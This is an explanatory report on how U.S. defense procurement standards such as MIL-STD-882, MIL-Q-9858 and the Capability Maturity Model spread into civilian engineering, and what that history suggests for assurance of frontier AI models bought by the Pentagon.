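# Pentagon Procurement as a Source of Industry-Wide Assurance Standards: The Precedents and Frontier AI

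## How a military purchasing requirement can become an industry standard

The United States Defense Department's contracts for aircraft, electronics, software and services often cover more than what the supplier must deliver. They can also specify how the supplier designs and tests the item, which records it keeps and who inspects the work. Civilian engineers have several times adopted requirements that the department first wrote for its own suppliers, including MIL-STD-882, a military standard for finding and reducing a system's hazards during design. At least one ambitious attempt to set such a standard, the Orange Book of 1983, largely failed. It was a set of criteria for grading the security of computer products.

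Such requirements aim to provide what engineers call assurance, which is justified confidence, from analysis, testing or outside review, that a system has the safety or security properties its maker claims. Assurance is again an issue with frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose AI models. The Defense Department (which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since 2025) also buys these models, and a contract is one of the few ways a government can demand evidence from their makers without first passing a law.

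### From solicitation to subcontractor

A supplier has to follow a military standard only when a contract cites it. The Department of Defense's *Defense Standardization Program (DSP) Procedures* (2014), the manual for writing and using such documents, distinguishes standards from specifications and handbooks. A defense specification sets requirements for a product, while a defense standard sets them for a process, procedure, practice or method. A defense handbook only gives guidance, and officials may not use one to impose requirements.

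A standard starts to become an obligation in the solicitation, the government's published request for offers. Officials choose the standards that the purchase needs and tailor them, which means rewriting, extracting or dropping individual requirements until those left are worth their cost. Quality standards enter the contract through a fill-in clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing. Under *52.246-11 Higher-Level Contract Quality Requirement* (2014), the contracting officer writes in the title, number, date and tailoring of a standard, and the contractor must comply with it. A companion provision, *46.202-4 Higher-level contract quality requirements*, makes such a standard necessary for complex or critical items, and for work that needs control over areas such as design, in-process checks and testing. Bidders could once tick a box for the standard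 they preferred, but officials removed that option in 2014 so that the government would have to judge which standard the work called for. Once both sides sign, ignoring the standard is a breach of contract.

The contractor must then pass the requirement on to its own suppliers, which contract lawyers call flow-down. The quality clause requires it to include the applicable parts of the standard, and the duty to pass them further down, in subcontracts for critical and complex items and in others whose technical content demands similar controls. Large contractors build flow-down into their ordinary purchasing terms. Honeywell's *Supplier Supplemental Provisions Under Fixed Price US Government Contracts for Commercial Items*, for example, requires each supplier to put the appropriate federal clauses into every lower-tier subcontract and purchase order. A machine shop three tiers down can therefore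 end up following a rule the Pentagon chose, even if the shop has never dealt with the Pentagon.

Flow-down is much weaker for commercial goods. For subcontracts covering commercial products and services, the Federal Acquisition Regulation limits the mandatory clauses to a fixed list of those that implement a statute or executive order or match customary commercial practice. The clause containing the list lets the contractor add only a minimal number of others. Under Textron Systems' *General Terms Conditions Attachment I*, for example, a seller of a commercial product takes on only the mandatory clauses. The Coalition for Government Procurement, a trade association whose members bear the cost of the clauses, reported in its *Commercial Item Clauses White Paper* (2025) that the list grew from four clauses in 1995 to 27 in January 2025. The government has been rewriting the whole regulation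 since 2025, though the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 44 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026) still has a separate subpart for commercial subcontracts. A requirement based on a statute can therefore reach much further down a commercial supply chain than one added by a contracting officer. This matters for frontier AI because the companies that make the models also sell them to the general public.

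Someone also has to check that the requirement is met. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a workshop report on lessons for AI standards, adopts the international definition of conformity assessment as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", by testing, inspection, auditing, certification or accreditation. A tester measures the product, while an auditor examines records and working practice. A certifier formally states that the product or firm complies, and an accreditation body vouches for the certifier. The amount of checking depends on the stakes of the purchase. The types of quality requirement in the rewritten *Part 46* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (2025) range from those for commercial products, through reliance on the contractor's own inspection, to the higher-level standards.

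### What each kind of requirement can show

A product requirement states a property of the delivered item, for instance that a connector still carries current after a set number of hours in salt spray. A passed test shows that the sample had the property under the test conditions. That is good evidence when the connectors are much alike and the test resembles real use. Software is a harder case because, according to *The Use of Formal Methods*, a book chapter on safety-related systems, engineers have no practical statistical method, including testing, for assessing software risk at anything like the level they need. Their requirements for software therefore mostly concern how people develop it.

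Those are process requirements, which show that people did certain work. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA paper by Graydon and Holloway on whether software safety standards are effective, uses the example of DO-178C, the software standard for civil aircraft. The developer shows that reviewers went through the software requirements, or that the tests exercised a specified part of the code's structure, and the certifier infers quality from that. None of the standard's requirements directly measures what the software contributes to the aircraft's safety, or even whether the software is correct. The certifier's inference may well be right, but it supports correctness more than safety, because a program can exactly meet a specification that is itself dangerous. Graydon and Holloway cite some evidence that faulty requirements are a bigger problem than faulty implementation.

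An evaluation scheme, such as the Orange Book, combines a set of criteria with an evaluator and a published verdict. It appeals to buyers who can't examine an operating system themselves but can read a grade. The grade shows that an evaluator judged one version of the product to meet the criteria. It doesn't show whether the criteria cover the threats that matter, and after enough updates it describes a version that is no longer sold. Narayanan and colleagues recommend that government agencies set up procedures for retesting AI systems as they change. This is sensible, but it means that an evaluation scheme for AI would take a lot of labor.

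### Routes into civilian work

A military requirement spreads most simply through a shared production line. A manufacturer that must follow military rules for some customers may find it cheaper to follow them for all customers than to keep two sets of procedures. Some military approvals encourage this. According to the Defense Standardization Program's *Qualification*, the Pentagon qualifies some suppliers by production line rather than item by item. Civilian orders made on a qualified line then go through the same process. A requirement does not spread this way when the supplier can cheaply build a separate version for the government.

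A civilian regulator can also bring a military standard into its own rules. Federal rail-safety officials did this in *49 C.F.R. Appendix C to Part 236*, which recognizes MIL-STD-882C, the January 1993 edition, as a source of suitable risk analysis for certain signal and train control products. Regulators can also borrow more loosely. When staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed American nuclear plants, drafted quality assurance criteria for those plants, they considered requirements in use at the Defense Department and NASA alongside their own experience with reactors. Once a regulator has acted, the Pentagon's share of the market no longer matters, because the rule binds firms that have never sought a defense contract.

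Standards bodies are a third route by which defense requirements can reach civilian industry, and the nuclear criteria later followed it. ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society, kept the criteria's 18-part structure in its own quality standard, NQA-1. The Federal Acquisition Regulation now lists NQA-1 among the standards that a contracting officer can cite, so government contracts can use a civilian standard partly derived from defense rules. Calling NQA-1 a Pentagon standard would overstate the connection, because the commission's staff named the defense rules as only one of their sources.

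Since the 1990s, policy has favored civilian standards over military ones. The Department of Defense's *Document Waivers* explains that officials had been citing military documents automatically, which often raised costs, limited innovation and made it hard to tell which requirements were critical. For about two decades, until September 2014, staff needed a waiver to impose a detailed specification or standard. The preference for civilian standards still applies. A 1996 statute, cited in the Department of Defense manual, requires federal agencies to use private-sector standards instead of government ones unless that is unlawful or impractical. Staff are to write a new defense standard only for processes that are unique to the military or need substantial military changes. The Defense Standardization Program's *Policy and Guidance* also calls for using non-government standards as much as possible.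 Under these rules, a Pentagon that wanted to shape AI assurance would first look for a suitable civilian standard to cite, and its influence would come from choosing and enforcing that standard.

Engineers also carry methods between industries when they change jobs. Someone who has spent ten years writing hazard analyses for the Air Force will still know how to write them after joining a medical device maker. This route is plausible, but it is the hardest to document because it leaves the fewest written records. Graydon and Holloway describe a teaching effect in which developers read a standard, learn the recommended techniques and form habits that would improve their systems even if nobody assessed compliance.

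Lastly, other buyers can rely on the military's testing. The Pentagon tests some products before it awards any contract and lists those that pass in a database of qualified products, and civilian buyers can order from that list. There is decent evidence that industry valued this service. When the department cancelled military specifications that contained qualification requirements, aerospace companies and their trade bodies founded a council in March 1997, with the department's cooperation, to run their own approved lists. The Defense Standardization Program describes the council as filling a void.

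### What would count as success

The first test is civilian adoption, meaning that firms took up the requirement without a contractual duty to do so. Regulations, standards catalogues and company procedures usually show whether this happened. The second test, lasting use, is harder to meet. A firm may comply only while a large customer insists, so the best evidence comes from cases in which civilians kept following the requirement after the Pentagon cancelled or replaced its document. Even then, they may have continued either because the practice helped them or because a regulator had meanwhile written it into law.

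The last test is whether the standard made systems safer or more secure, which adoption does not prove. People usually argue that it did by pointing to an industry that follows the standard and has a good record. Researchers make roughly this argument in an abstract for the Federal Aviation Administration, where they say that complying with the aviation software standards is generally expensive but that the standards have helped produce software with excellent operating histories. However, their study looked for cheaper ways to assure software and did not set out to measure that effect.

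Graydon and Holloway find the argument from history unconvincing. Careful developers may both follow standards and build safe systems, so their care may explain the safety. Several participants in the workshop behind the paper thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards. The correlation between following a standard and building safe systems is also hard to measure, because standards are revised, some assessors are reportedly lenient, and the worst failures are very rare. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a billion operating hours takes about three billion hours without a failure, which few systems ever accumulate. A good record with one technology also doesn't automatically carry over to a new one. A ban on most backward jumps in a program may have prevented errors in assembly language, the low-level code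 of early computing, but it makes no sense for most modern languages.

The standards may still be useful, but Graydon and Holloway hold that too little is known to say. The question is hard partly because "works" has several meanings. A standard might reduce uncertainty about how a system will behave, prevent particular known mistakes, make developers more competent, keep incompetent ones out, or give a certifier the power to refuse approval. It can do one of these without doing the others. Critics of the Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating computer products that replaced the Orange Book, complain that it has had little visible effect on the number of known vulnerabilities. If they are right, the scheme was adopted without achieving, by that measure, what buyers presumably wanted from it.

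### Three positions on frontier AI

There are roughly three views on whether the Pentagon could do for frontier AI what it did for hazard analysis. The optimistic view is that its purchasing power can set norms for the whole industry. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, argues that the federal government's purchasing power made its cybersecurity framework a de facto standard worldwide, and that procurement rules for AI could do the same. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *CMMC for AI?* (2026), expects something similar from section 1513 of the defense policy act for fiscal 2026, which orders a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys. The second view is that the Pentagon buys too little of what AI companies sell, and evaluates too slowly, to influence them. Some of the best evidence for this comes from people who do not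 hold this view. Crowell & Moring also point out that CMMC, the department's cybersecurity certification for contractors, took from the fiscal 2020 act until autumn 2025 to finalize, and the Department of Defense manual lists rapidly evolving technology among the reasons not to standardize. The third view is that the Pentagon would require the wrong things, such as protection of its systems against theft and tampering, when the public needs evidence about how the models behave. Doubts like Graydon and Holloway's about what compliance proves support this view, though they wrote about software for aircraft and cars and took no side on AI procurement.

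## MIL-STD-882 and the spread of system safety engineering

MIL-STD-882 sets out the Defense Department's approach to designing out hazards, which engineers call system safety. The Air Force developed the approach for nuclear missiles, and NASA and federal rail regulators later adopted it in different ways. It is probably the best precedent for the view that defense contracts can shape civilian engineering, although commercial aviation and nuclear power mostly developed their own approaches.

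### From crash investigations to missile contracts

After the Second World War, the Air Force learned about safety mainly from its crashes. Investigators worked out what had caused an accident, engineers fixed it, and the fix eventually entered standards and regulations. This approach, which engineers called "fly-fix-fly", made identical accidents rarer, but many new ones occurred. Leveson (2003) reports in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* that the Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and that 8,547 people died in them. The usual explanation was pilot error, but many flight engineers in the aircraft industry disagreed and argued that designers had to build safety into an aircraft just as they built in performance and stability. The term "system safety" may date from a 1954 seminar paper by C.O. Miller, an aviation safety pioneer.

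Ballistic missiles had no pilots, so their accidents couldn't be blamed on pilot error. On the early Atlas and Titan programs, safety was the responsibility of every designer and manager, which left nobody responsible for hazards where their work met. Within 18 months of the 71 Atlas F missiles becoming operational, four blew up in their silos during operational testing. In one case, the designers of the silo elevator had chosen its counterweights for raising a fueled missile, without considering that the crew would have to lower it again during a test. The drive mechanism held the missile until the last five feet, and then the missile fell and destroyed the silo. In another silo, managers continued a test despite high oxygen levels and against the safety engineer's advice, and the missile burned. Correcting all the faults that investigators found would have cost so much that the government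 retired the weapon system and brought forward its successor, Minuteman.

Under the fly-fix-fly approach, engineers need at least one accident to learn each lesson, which is unacceptable with nuclear weapons. In 1962 the Air Force's Ballistic Systems Division published the first military specification on system safety, and Minuteman became the first weapon with a formal system safety program in its contract. The Army soon adopted system safety because it was losing many people in helicopter accidents, and the Navy followed. A 1966 directive extended the requirement to all Defense Department development and modification contracts. The Navy's submarine reactor program, however, kept its own approach.

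The first edition of MIL-STD-882 came out in 1969. Leveson dates it to June, but the cover of the Department of Defense's 1977 revision, MIL-STD-882A (*System Safety Program Requirements*), gives July 15.

### Editions since 1969

The department issued 882B in 1984 and 882C in 1993. 882C told contractors in some detail how to do the work, an approach that fell out of favor during the 1990s reform of military specifications. 882D, issued in February 2000, therefore specified "What, not how", in the words of Walker's conference presentation on the next revision, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012). Leveson called 882D watered down. She also wrote that Defense Secretary William Perry had abolished all military standards in 1994, which seems too strong. The cover of 882D, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), lists 882C as the edition it replaced, so the standard probably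 never lapsed formally.

Although the text of 882D was looser, the department made the rules for using it firmer. Walker notes that a 2004 policy memo required 882D in all developmental and sustaining engineering, and that the department's main acquisition instruction included the requirement from 2008. In May 2012, 882E restored the task descriptions that 882D had dropped, because people in government and industry had asked for them. The 25 tasks include a preliminary hazard analysis, a hazard tracking system and a safety assessment report. Each task applies only if the contract names it. If a contract cites 882E without naming any tasks, only the definitions and general requirements bind the contractor.

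The latest revision, Change 1 to 882E, is dated September 27, 2023. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, its purpose was to incorporate the department's new policy on civilian harm. That policy called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as the ability to abort an attack after launch. Change 1 adds civilian-harm requirements to the examples of requirements that a program should identify, write into its specifications and pass on to subcontractors.

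There is no 882F yet. GlobalSpec, a commercial catalogue of standards, marks Change 1 as current in *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). Its entry for an older notice, *Standard Practice for System Safety* (1996), listed no newer edition in September 2026. A Department of the Air Force (2026) safety supplement dated May 1 still refers to 882E. Officials were working slowly toward a revision in 2024. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force would draft 882F if the department decided to keep a military standard.

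### The method, with a worked example

MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2012), sets out eight steps, from documenting the approach to managing risk over the system's life. For example, suppose engineers designing a metro train worry that its doors could open between stations (all the figures for this train are invented).

The engineers first record the hazard, a condition that could lead to an accident (a "mishap" in 882E). Here the hazard is a door controller that can open the doors while the train is moving, and the mishap is a passenger falling out. To find hazards, they look at hardware, software, human operators and the connections between them, as well as accident records from similar systems. Each hazard goes into a tracking system that both the contractor and the government can see.

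They then rate the mishap's severity. There are four categories, and the worst plausible result decides which one applies:

- Catastrophic means death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
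- Marginal covers an injury that costs at least one working day, moderate reversible environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible is anything smaller.

A fall from a moving train can kill, so this mishap is Catastrophic.

Probability comes next, on a scale from A (Frequent) to F (Eliminated). Engineers may go by verbal descriptions such as "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item", but 882E prefers numbers where representative data exist, and an optional appendix gives example bands. The combination of severity and probability determines the risk level:

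| Probability (example band) | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent (0.1 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B, Probable (0.01 to 0.1) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C, Occasional (0.001 to 0.01) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D, Remote (0.000001 to 0.001) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E, Improbable (below 0.000001) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
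| F, Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

Suppose the controller wrongly opens the doors of a moving train once in a million operating hours, and one such opening in ten kills someone. That is one death per ten million hours. A train that runs 5,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 150,000 hours, so the chance of a death over its life is about 0.015. This falls in band B, and the risk is High.

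The engineers now look for a fix, and 882E ranks the options by effectiveness. The best option is to remove the hazard through design, which isn't possible here because passengers need doors. The next best is to change the design so that the mishap is less likely or less severe, followed by engineered safety devices, then warnings, and lastly signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programs should avoid relying on that last group alone. An alarm in the driver's cab would rank below an interlock that cuts power to the door motors whenever the train is moving, but above a sign telling passengers not to lean on the doors.

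If the engineers choose the interlock, and it fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act, the chance of a death over the train's life falls to 0.000015, which is in band D and makes the risk Serious. Reducing the risk to Medium would take an interlock that fails less than once in 15,000 times. No interlock can lower the risk further, because the Catastrophic column has no Low cell and 882E reserves Eliminated for hazards that are no longer present. The calculation assumes that the interlock and the controller fail independently. If both rely on the same faulty speed sensor, the interlock may reduce the risk very little.

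The team must then verify that the interlock is in place and works, for example by sending a false door command during a test run. Before the system exposes anyone to the remaining risk, a designated official must formally accept that risk. A separate department instruction specifies which official accepts each level of risk. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the people who will use the system must also agree. If accidents after delivery show that the risk is greater than the team thought, someone must accept the revised risk too.

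MIL-STD-882E sets no maximum tolerable risk. It defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority is willing to accept without more mitigation, and that authority can accept a risk rated High. The method identifies hazards and the official responsible for accepting the risk, but it doesn't prevent that official from making a bad decision.

### What the matrix can hide

The matrix is the best-known part of the method and the easiest to criticize. One problem is that the grade depends on how engineers measure exposure. 882E lets them state probability over the life of one item, per hour of operation or by some other measure. For a fleet of 200 trains, the chance of a death over the life of the whole fleet is about 0.003 even with the interlock, which the example bands make Occasional and therefore High. Per operating hour, the chance is one in ten million even without the interlock,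 which makes it Improbable and therefore Medium. So the unprotected train gets a better grade than the protected fleet. 882E partly addresses this by requiring programs to document their numerical definitions of probability, and under its appendix they should also define the fleet size. A careful reviewer could spot the choice from this documentation, but not from the colored cell alone.

The matrix can also rank two hazards in the wrong order. A one in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million is Critical and Occasional, so the risk is Serious. A nine in 10,000 chance of losing $9 million is Critical and Remote, so the risk is Medium, even though the expected loss is $8,100, compared with $1,000 for the first hazard. Such reversals are possible because the categories are wide. Remote (level D) spans a factor of 1,000 in probability. Catastrophic has no upper limit, so an accident that kills one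 person gets the same severity rating as one that kills thousands.

The best reply is that engineers have to make decisions before they have good numbers. Leveson says that quantitative information usually doesn't exist early in design, when eliminating a hazard costs least, and that subjective judgments of likelihood are usually adequate for setting priorities. She cites an estimate that 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions affecting safety are made in the early phases. Programs can also use different definitions or a different matrix with formal approval. These points are a decent defense of using the matrix to decide which hazards need attention first and who must sign for them, but they don't justify comparing grades across programs or treating a Medium as a measurement.

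### Software

Failure rates are an even bigger problem for software. An engineer can estimate how often a relay will stick from records of similar relays. Software is usually written for one application, though, and 882E states that nobody can base the failure probability of a single software function on historical data. It therefore replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has over hazardous hardware. The control category and the severity of the possible mishap together give a criticality index, which determines how much analysis and testing the developers must do. For a Catastrophic mishap the categories work as follows:

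| Control category | Role of the software | Index | Required work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no possibility of a planned safe intervention | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2, Semi-autonomous | Controls it but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | Same as above |
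| 3, Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
| 4, Influential | Informs an operator whose action is not needed to avoid the mishap | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
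| 5, No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and supplies no safety information | 5 | None specific to safety |

For less severe mishaps the required work shrinks, down to safety testing alone at index 4.

Software that runs the train's door controller is Autonomous if nothing else can stop it. Adding the independent interlock probably makes it Semi-autonomous. The index is 1 either way, so the developers must still analyze their code, even though the interlock lowers the risk to passengers. This is sensible because nobody knows how often the interlock will have to intervene.

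If the developers skip work required at index 1, the program must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The manager then has to pay for the missing work or ask the proper authority to accept a High risk. This rule would create difficulties with commercial software, which 882E explicitly covers, because a buyer who can't see the code can't analyze it. The appendix suggests testing such a product's inputs and outputs, but this would not complete the work for index 1.

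These are nearly all process requirements, so Graydon and Holloway's doubts about what meeting such requirements proves apply here too. Completing them should raise confidence that the software meets its specification, but 882E relies on the hazard analysis to catch a specification that is itself dangerous. The Department of Defense's web page *System Safety Engineering* calls further development of the discipline imperative because of autonomous systems, AI and the growing complexity of software.

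### Civilian adoption, document by document

Many safety documents rate severity and probability, but that alone doesn't show that the idea came from MIL-STD-882. The best evidence is a citation of the standard or a record of who introduced the method.

The clearest citation is in rail, where federal signal and train control rules recognize 882C. The Defense Department has superseded that edition twice, first in 2000, but the rail rules keep it in civilian use. The rail example passes the test of lasting use, although that use is partly due to a regulator's rule and covers only part of the railroad.

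Until a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, NASA's safety work had focused on protecting industrial workers. The agency then commissioned General Electric and others to develop safety policies, and hired Jerome Lederer, who had led the seminars at which Miller gave his paper. Leveson writes that Lederer modeled much of NASA's program on those of the Air Force and the Defense Department, and that many of the same engineers and companies worked on both. This is good evidence that methods spread through the people who use them. But NASA was another government agency buying complex machines from partly the same contractors, so the case is weaker evidence about firms that sell to the public.

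The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's connection to MIL-STD-882 is much weaker. The agency has a copy of 882A in its files, which shows only that it received the document.

SAE International, an engineering society, publishes industry's own system safety standard, GEIA-STD-0010. The standard uses a multi-step method similar to 882E's, and Defense Department representatives help develop it. Because federal law favors private-sector standards, the department set up a working group in 2021 to look for an alternative to 882E. Hales reports that the group identified 31 candidates and found only one, Revision A of GEIA-STD-0010, worth a full evaluation. In December 2022 the group concluded that Revision A was not a viable replacement.

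The reasons Hales lists show what the Pentagon wanted from a standard. There was too little guidance on analyzing hardware, software and people, too few criteria for tracking hazards, no mandatory risk matrix, and no requirement to obtain approval before exposing people to a hazard. The language wasn't contractually binding, and the department had no license and would have had to buy copies. Some of these are real weaknesses in a purchasing document. But a candidate had to meet all ten of the group's criteria, including a compatible risk matrix and room for Defense Department guidance, so the test favored a standard very like 882E. In March 2023 the department's standardization council told the group to ask standards bodies what they could offer. The request still hadn't gone out in October 2024, when DeLuca and Vega described the group's progress.

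Defense work has also begun to borrow from civilian standards. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) describes how defense developers could apply ISO 26262, a civilian safety standard, to military systems. According to the paper, MIL-STD-882 gives a general method for classifying hazards but defines few specific measures for each level of risk.

### Where civilian industries took another road

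Commercial aviation shows that a dangerous industry can manage safety without the Pentagon's approach. Its designers also begin by identifying hazards, but in Leveson's account they then trace each hazard to components and give every component a reliability target. Together, the targets must keep the aircraft within the failure rate the Federal Aviation Administration requires. Designers add redundancy and other protection against failures, and learn from the accidents that still happen. Leveson thinks this largely fly-fix-fly approach works well in commercial aviation because airliner designs change slowly and regulation is tight. She adds that accident rates rose on aircraft with new technology such as fly-by-wire controls, where a computer sits between the pilot and the control surfaces. This would support her argument that experience loses value when technology changes, but her paper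 gives no figures for the increase.

Reliability and safety are different properties, as Leveson illustrates with a chemical reactor in England. Its programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all controls unchanged if any fault occurred. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added a catalyst and begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer kept the water flow low, as programmed, and the reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air. No component had failed, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident. An analysis that began with the hazard might have led the engineers to have the computer open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

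Nuclear plants relied instead on several independent barriers between the reactor and the public. If the barriers are independent, engineers can multiply their failure probabilities to get a very small probability that all of them fail. Leveson points out that replacing physical devices with software undermines the assumption of independence, which slowed the introduction of computers. The chemical industry's approach grew out of insurance needs, and its engineers often analyzed hazards late in the design, when they could only add protective devices.

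Military and space programs had more in common with each other than with any of these industries. Both needed new and very complex designs, used unproven technology and had limited opportunities to test. Similar engineering problems therefore seem to explain much of the spread of system safety, perhaps more than the Pentagon's purchasing power. Several American companies built both military aircraft and airliners, but this evidently wasn't enough to make civil aviation adopt the military method.

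### Whether it reduced accidents

The evidence that system safety prevented accidents is mostly anecdotal. Minuteman had a formal system safety program and Atlas did not, but Minuteman also used solid fuel, which avoided many of the dangers of handling liquid propellants. The Defense Department required system safety on all its development contracts from 1966, so later military programs offer no obvious comparison group. The Air Force's losses up to 1966 explain why engineers wanted a new approach, but they don't measure how well it worked.

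Leveson's other cases involve organizations that cut the method back or applied it only partly. In 1999 a Titan rocket put a Milstar communications satellite into a useless orbit. The satellite cost $800 million and the launcher $433 million. The program office had reduced its system safety work during operations, and its risk analysis covered only problems that had occurred on earlier launches. The office rated the preparation of software constants as low risk because nothing had gone wrong with it before, and this was a critical factor in the loss. Another contractor damaged satellites 26 times in two years of manufacturing, twice with a forklift. Investigators found that the system safety staff had never looked at manufacturing, because existing industrial safety activities covered that phase.

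Both stories make it plausible that hazard analysis would have helped. But Leveson picked them because something went wrong. A fair test would also include programs that skipped the analysis and had no accident, and programs that did everything MIL-STD-882 required and still had an accident.

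## Quality and software-process standards that began in defense contracts

Researchers have come closer to a fair test with two other standards that grew out of defense contracts. ISO 9001 is the international standard for quality management, and the Capability Maturity Model is a scale for grading software developers. Both spread much further than MIL-STD-882, into businesses unrelated to weapons. Both also check how a firm works and mostly don't examine its products, which seems to be a large part of why they spread.

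### From MIL-Q-9858 to ISO 9000

After the Second World War, American military buyers had to enforce a mass of separate product specifications. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, they turned to a standard for the supplier's whole quality system, so that evaluating the supplier's procedures could replace some of the detailed product inspections. The first edition, MIL-Q-9858, came out on April 9, 1959, and its catalogue entry, NPFC's *Quality Program Requirements* (1959), lists it as six pages long. It required the contractor to set up a quality control system and let a government representative monitor it. The December 1963 revision, the Department of Defense's *MIL-Q-9858A, Military Specification* (1963), applied to any supplies or services when a contract cited it.

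Under the 1963 text, contractors developed and documented their own quality programs, which covered everything from design to site installation. The government could disapprove a program if its procedures didn't achieve their objectives. In a master's thesis, *The Use of International Standards Organization ISO 9000 Quality Assurance Standards*, the Navy officer Beckerdite (1992) complains that this was an attempt to inspect quality into the product. That seems a little unfair, because a note reserves the specification for complex items for which inspection and testing alone are not enough, and calls for control of the manufacturing process as well.

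NATO adopted the provisions of MIL-Q-9858A in 1968 as its Allied Quality Assurance Publication 1 (AQAP-1), according to the National Research Council's *Elements of ISO 9000* (1998). Allies used the AQAPs when one government's inspectors oversaw a supplier on behalf of another. Britain then adopted them almost unchanged. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Standards in Defence News* (1987) describes the ministry's own quality standards, issued in 1973, as identical with NATO's. The National Research Council dates the British adoption to 1970, but the ministry is probably the better authority on its own documents. The historical record in *Defence Standard 05-91*, a later British standard, also lists AQAP-1 among its predecessors.

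Defense quality standards moved into civilian commerce in 1979, when the British Standards Institution published BS 5750. Lukey's *Quality Assurance* traces it to the procurement standards of the ministry and NATO. The requirements changed less than who checked them. The ministry wanted suppliers to take more responsibility for quality, and a minister told Parliament that this policy had already let it halve its quality assurance staff (Hansard, 1981). A year later, the same minister announced that the British Standards Institution would run an independent scheme, using BS 5750, to assess defense subcontractors (Hansard, 1982). Private assessors were taking over work that government inspectors had done. *A Standard Fit for Neoliberalism* (Gibbon and Henriksen, 2012) describes a wider literature that links the growth of standards, audits and certification to a shrinking state, and the British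 case fits that account well.

The International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies, issued the ISO 9000 series in 1987. The National Research Council says that the series was created from the American, NATO and British predecessors. ISO 9001, the most comprehensive of the series, covered firms that design as well as make their products. ISO 9002 left out design and servicing, and ISO 9003 covered only final inspection and testing. Beckerdite compared ISO 9001 with MIL-Q-9858A paragraph by paragraph, and reproduced a similar comparison by the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The main differences were these:

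| Subject | MIL-Q-9858A | ISO 9001 (1987) |
|---|---|---|
| Management | No single person or department responsible for the whole program | Written commitment to quality, and a named representative responsible for the system |
| Design | No section on design control | A full section on design control |
| Training | No specific demand for trained inspectors | Trained staff for inspection and other checks |
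| Measuring equipment | A detailed military calibration standard | General requirements |
| Cost of quality | A paragraph on costs related to quality | None |
| Customer's access | Government review of the whole program, inspection at subcontractors and use of the contractor's test equipment | Mostly left to the individual contract |

The core of the American standard survived: written procedures, control of documents and purchases, inspection, records, and a way of dealing with defective items. A panel at an industry and government meeting judged the two standards generally equivalent. Beckerdite thought the dropped paragraphs mostly gave the government legal rights and had little to do with a good quality program. He may be right about how a factory should run, but those paragraphs also let the customer check the factory for itself.

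### What the auditor sees

Suppose a company's approved design for an electric kettle has a plastic handle that softens near boiling point. An ISO 9001 auditor would check that the company gives workers the current drawing, calibrates its thermometers, keeps test records, and sets rejected kettles aside. The auditor would also look for evidence that engineers had reviewed the design. If the engineers had reviewed it badly but recorded the review properly, the company could pass the audit with a kettle that burns people.

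The system should eventually catch such a fault. The National Research Council gives three principles for ISO 9000: firms document the processes that affect quality, keep records of important decisions, and improve through audits, corrective action and management review. Customer complaints about the handle should therefore reach the designers. But the panel that Beckerdite cites rated both ISO 9000 and MIL-Q-9858A as weak in continuous improvement, so the third principle seems to have been mostly aspirational in the early years.

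Certifying the product itself costs more because somebody has to test it. Lukey gives the example of Britain's Kitemark, which a firm can use only if its quality system satisfies BS 5750 and there is objective evidence that the product meets the British Standard for that product. ISO 9001 certification covers only the quality system. An AI developer could satisfy a similar process standard by documenting its training runs and signing off its own tests, and the auditor might learn very little about how the model behaves.

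### The Capability Maturity Model

By the 1980s the Defense Department depended heavily on software that often arrived late and over budget. It needed a way to judge developers before signing a contract. The Air Force gave the task to MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, and the Software Engineering Institute, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that the department funds. Work began in November 1986. Humphrey (1987), in *Characterizing the Software Process*, presented a maturity framework the following June. In September, Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues (1987), in *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors*, described how to apply it to bidders. The institute developed this work into the Capability Maturity Model, which has five levels:

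| Level | How the organization develops software |
|---|---|
| 1, Initial | Few stable procedures; results depend on the talent and effort of individuals |
| 2, Repeatable | Each project controls its requirements, schedule, costs and software versions, so the team can repeat an earlier success |
| 3, Defined | The whole organization shares a documented process, trains people in it and adapts it to each project |
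| 4, Managed | Managers set numerical targets for quality and measure the process against them |
| 5, Optimizing | Staff use the measurements to prevent defects and to try out better methods |

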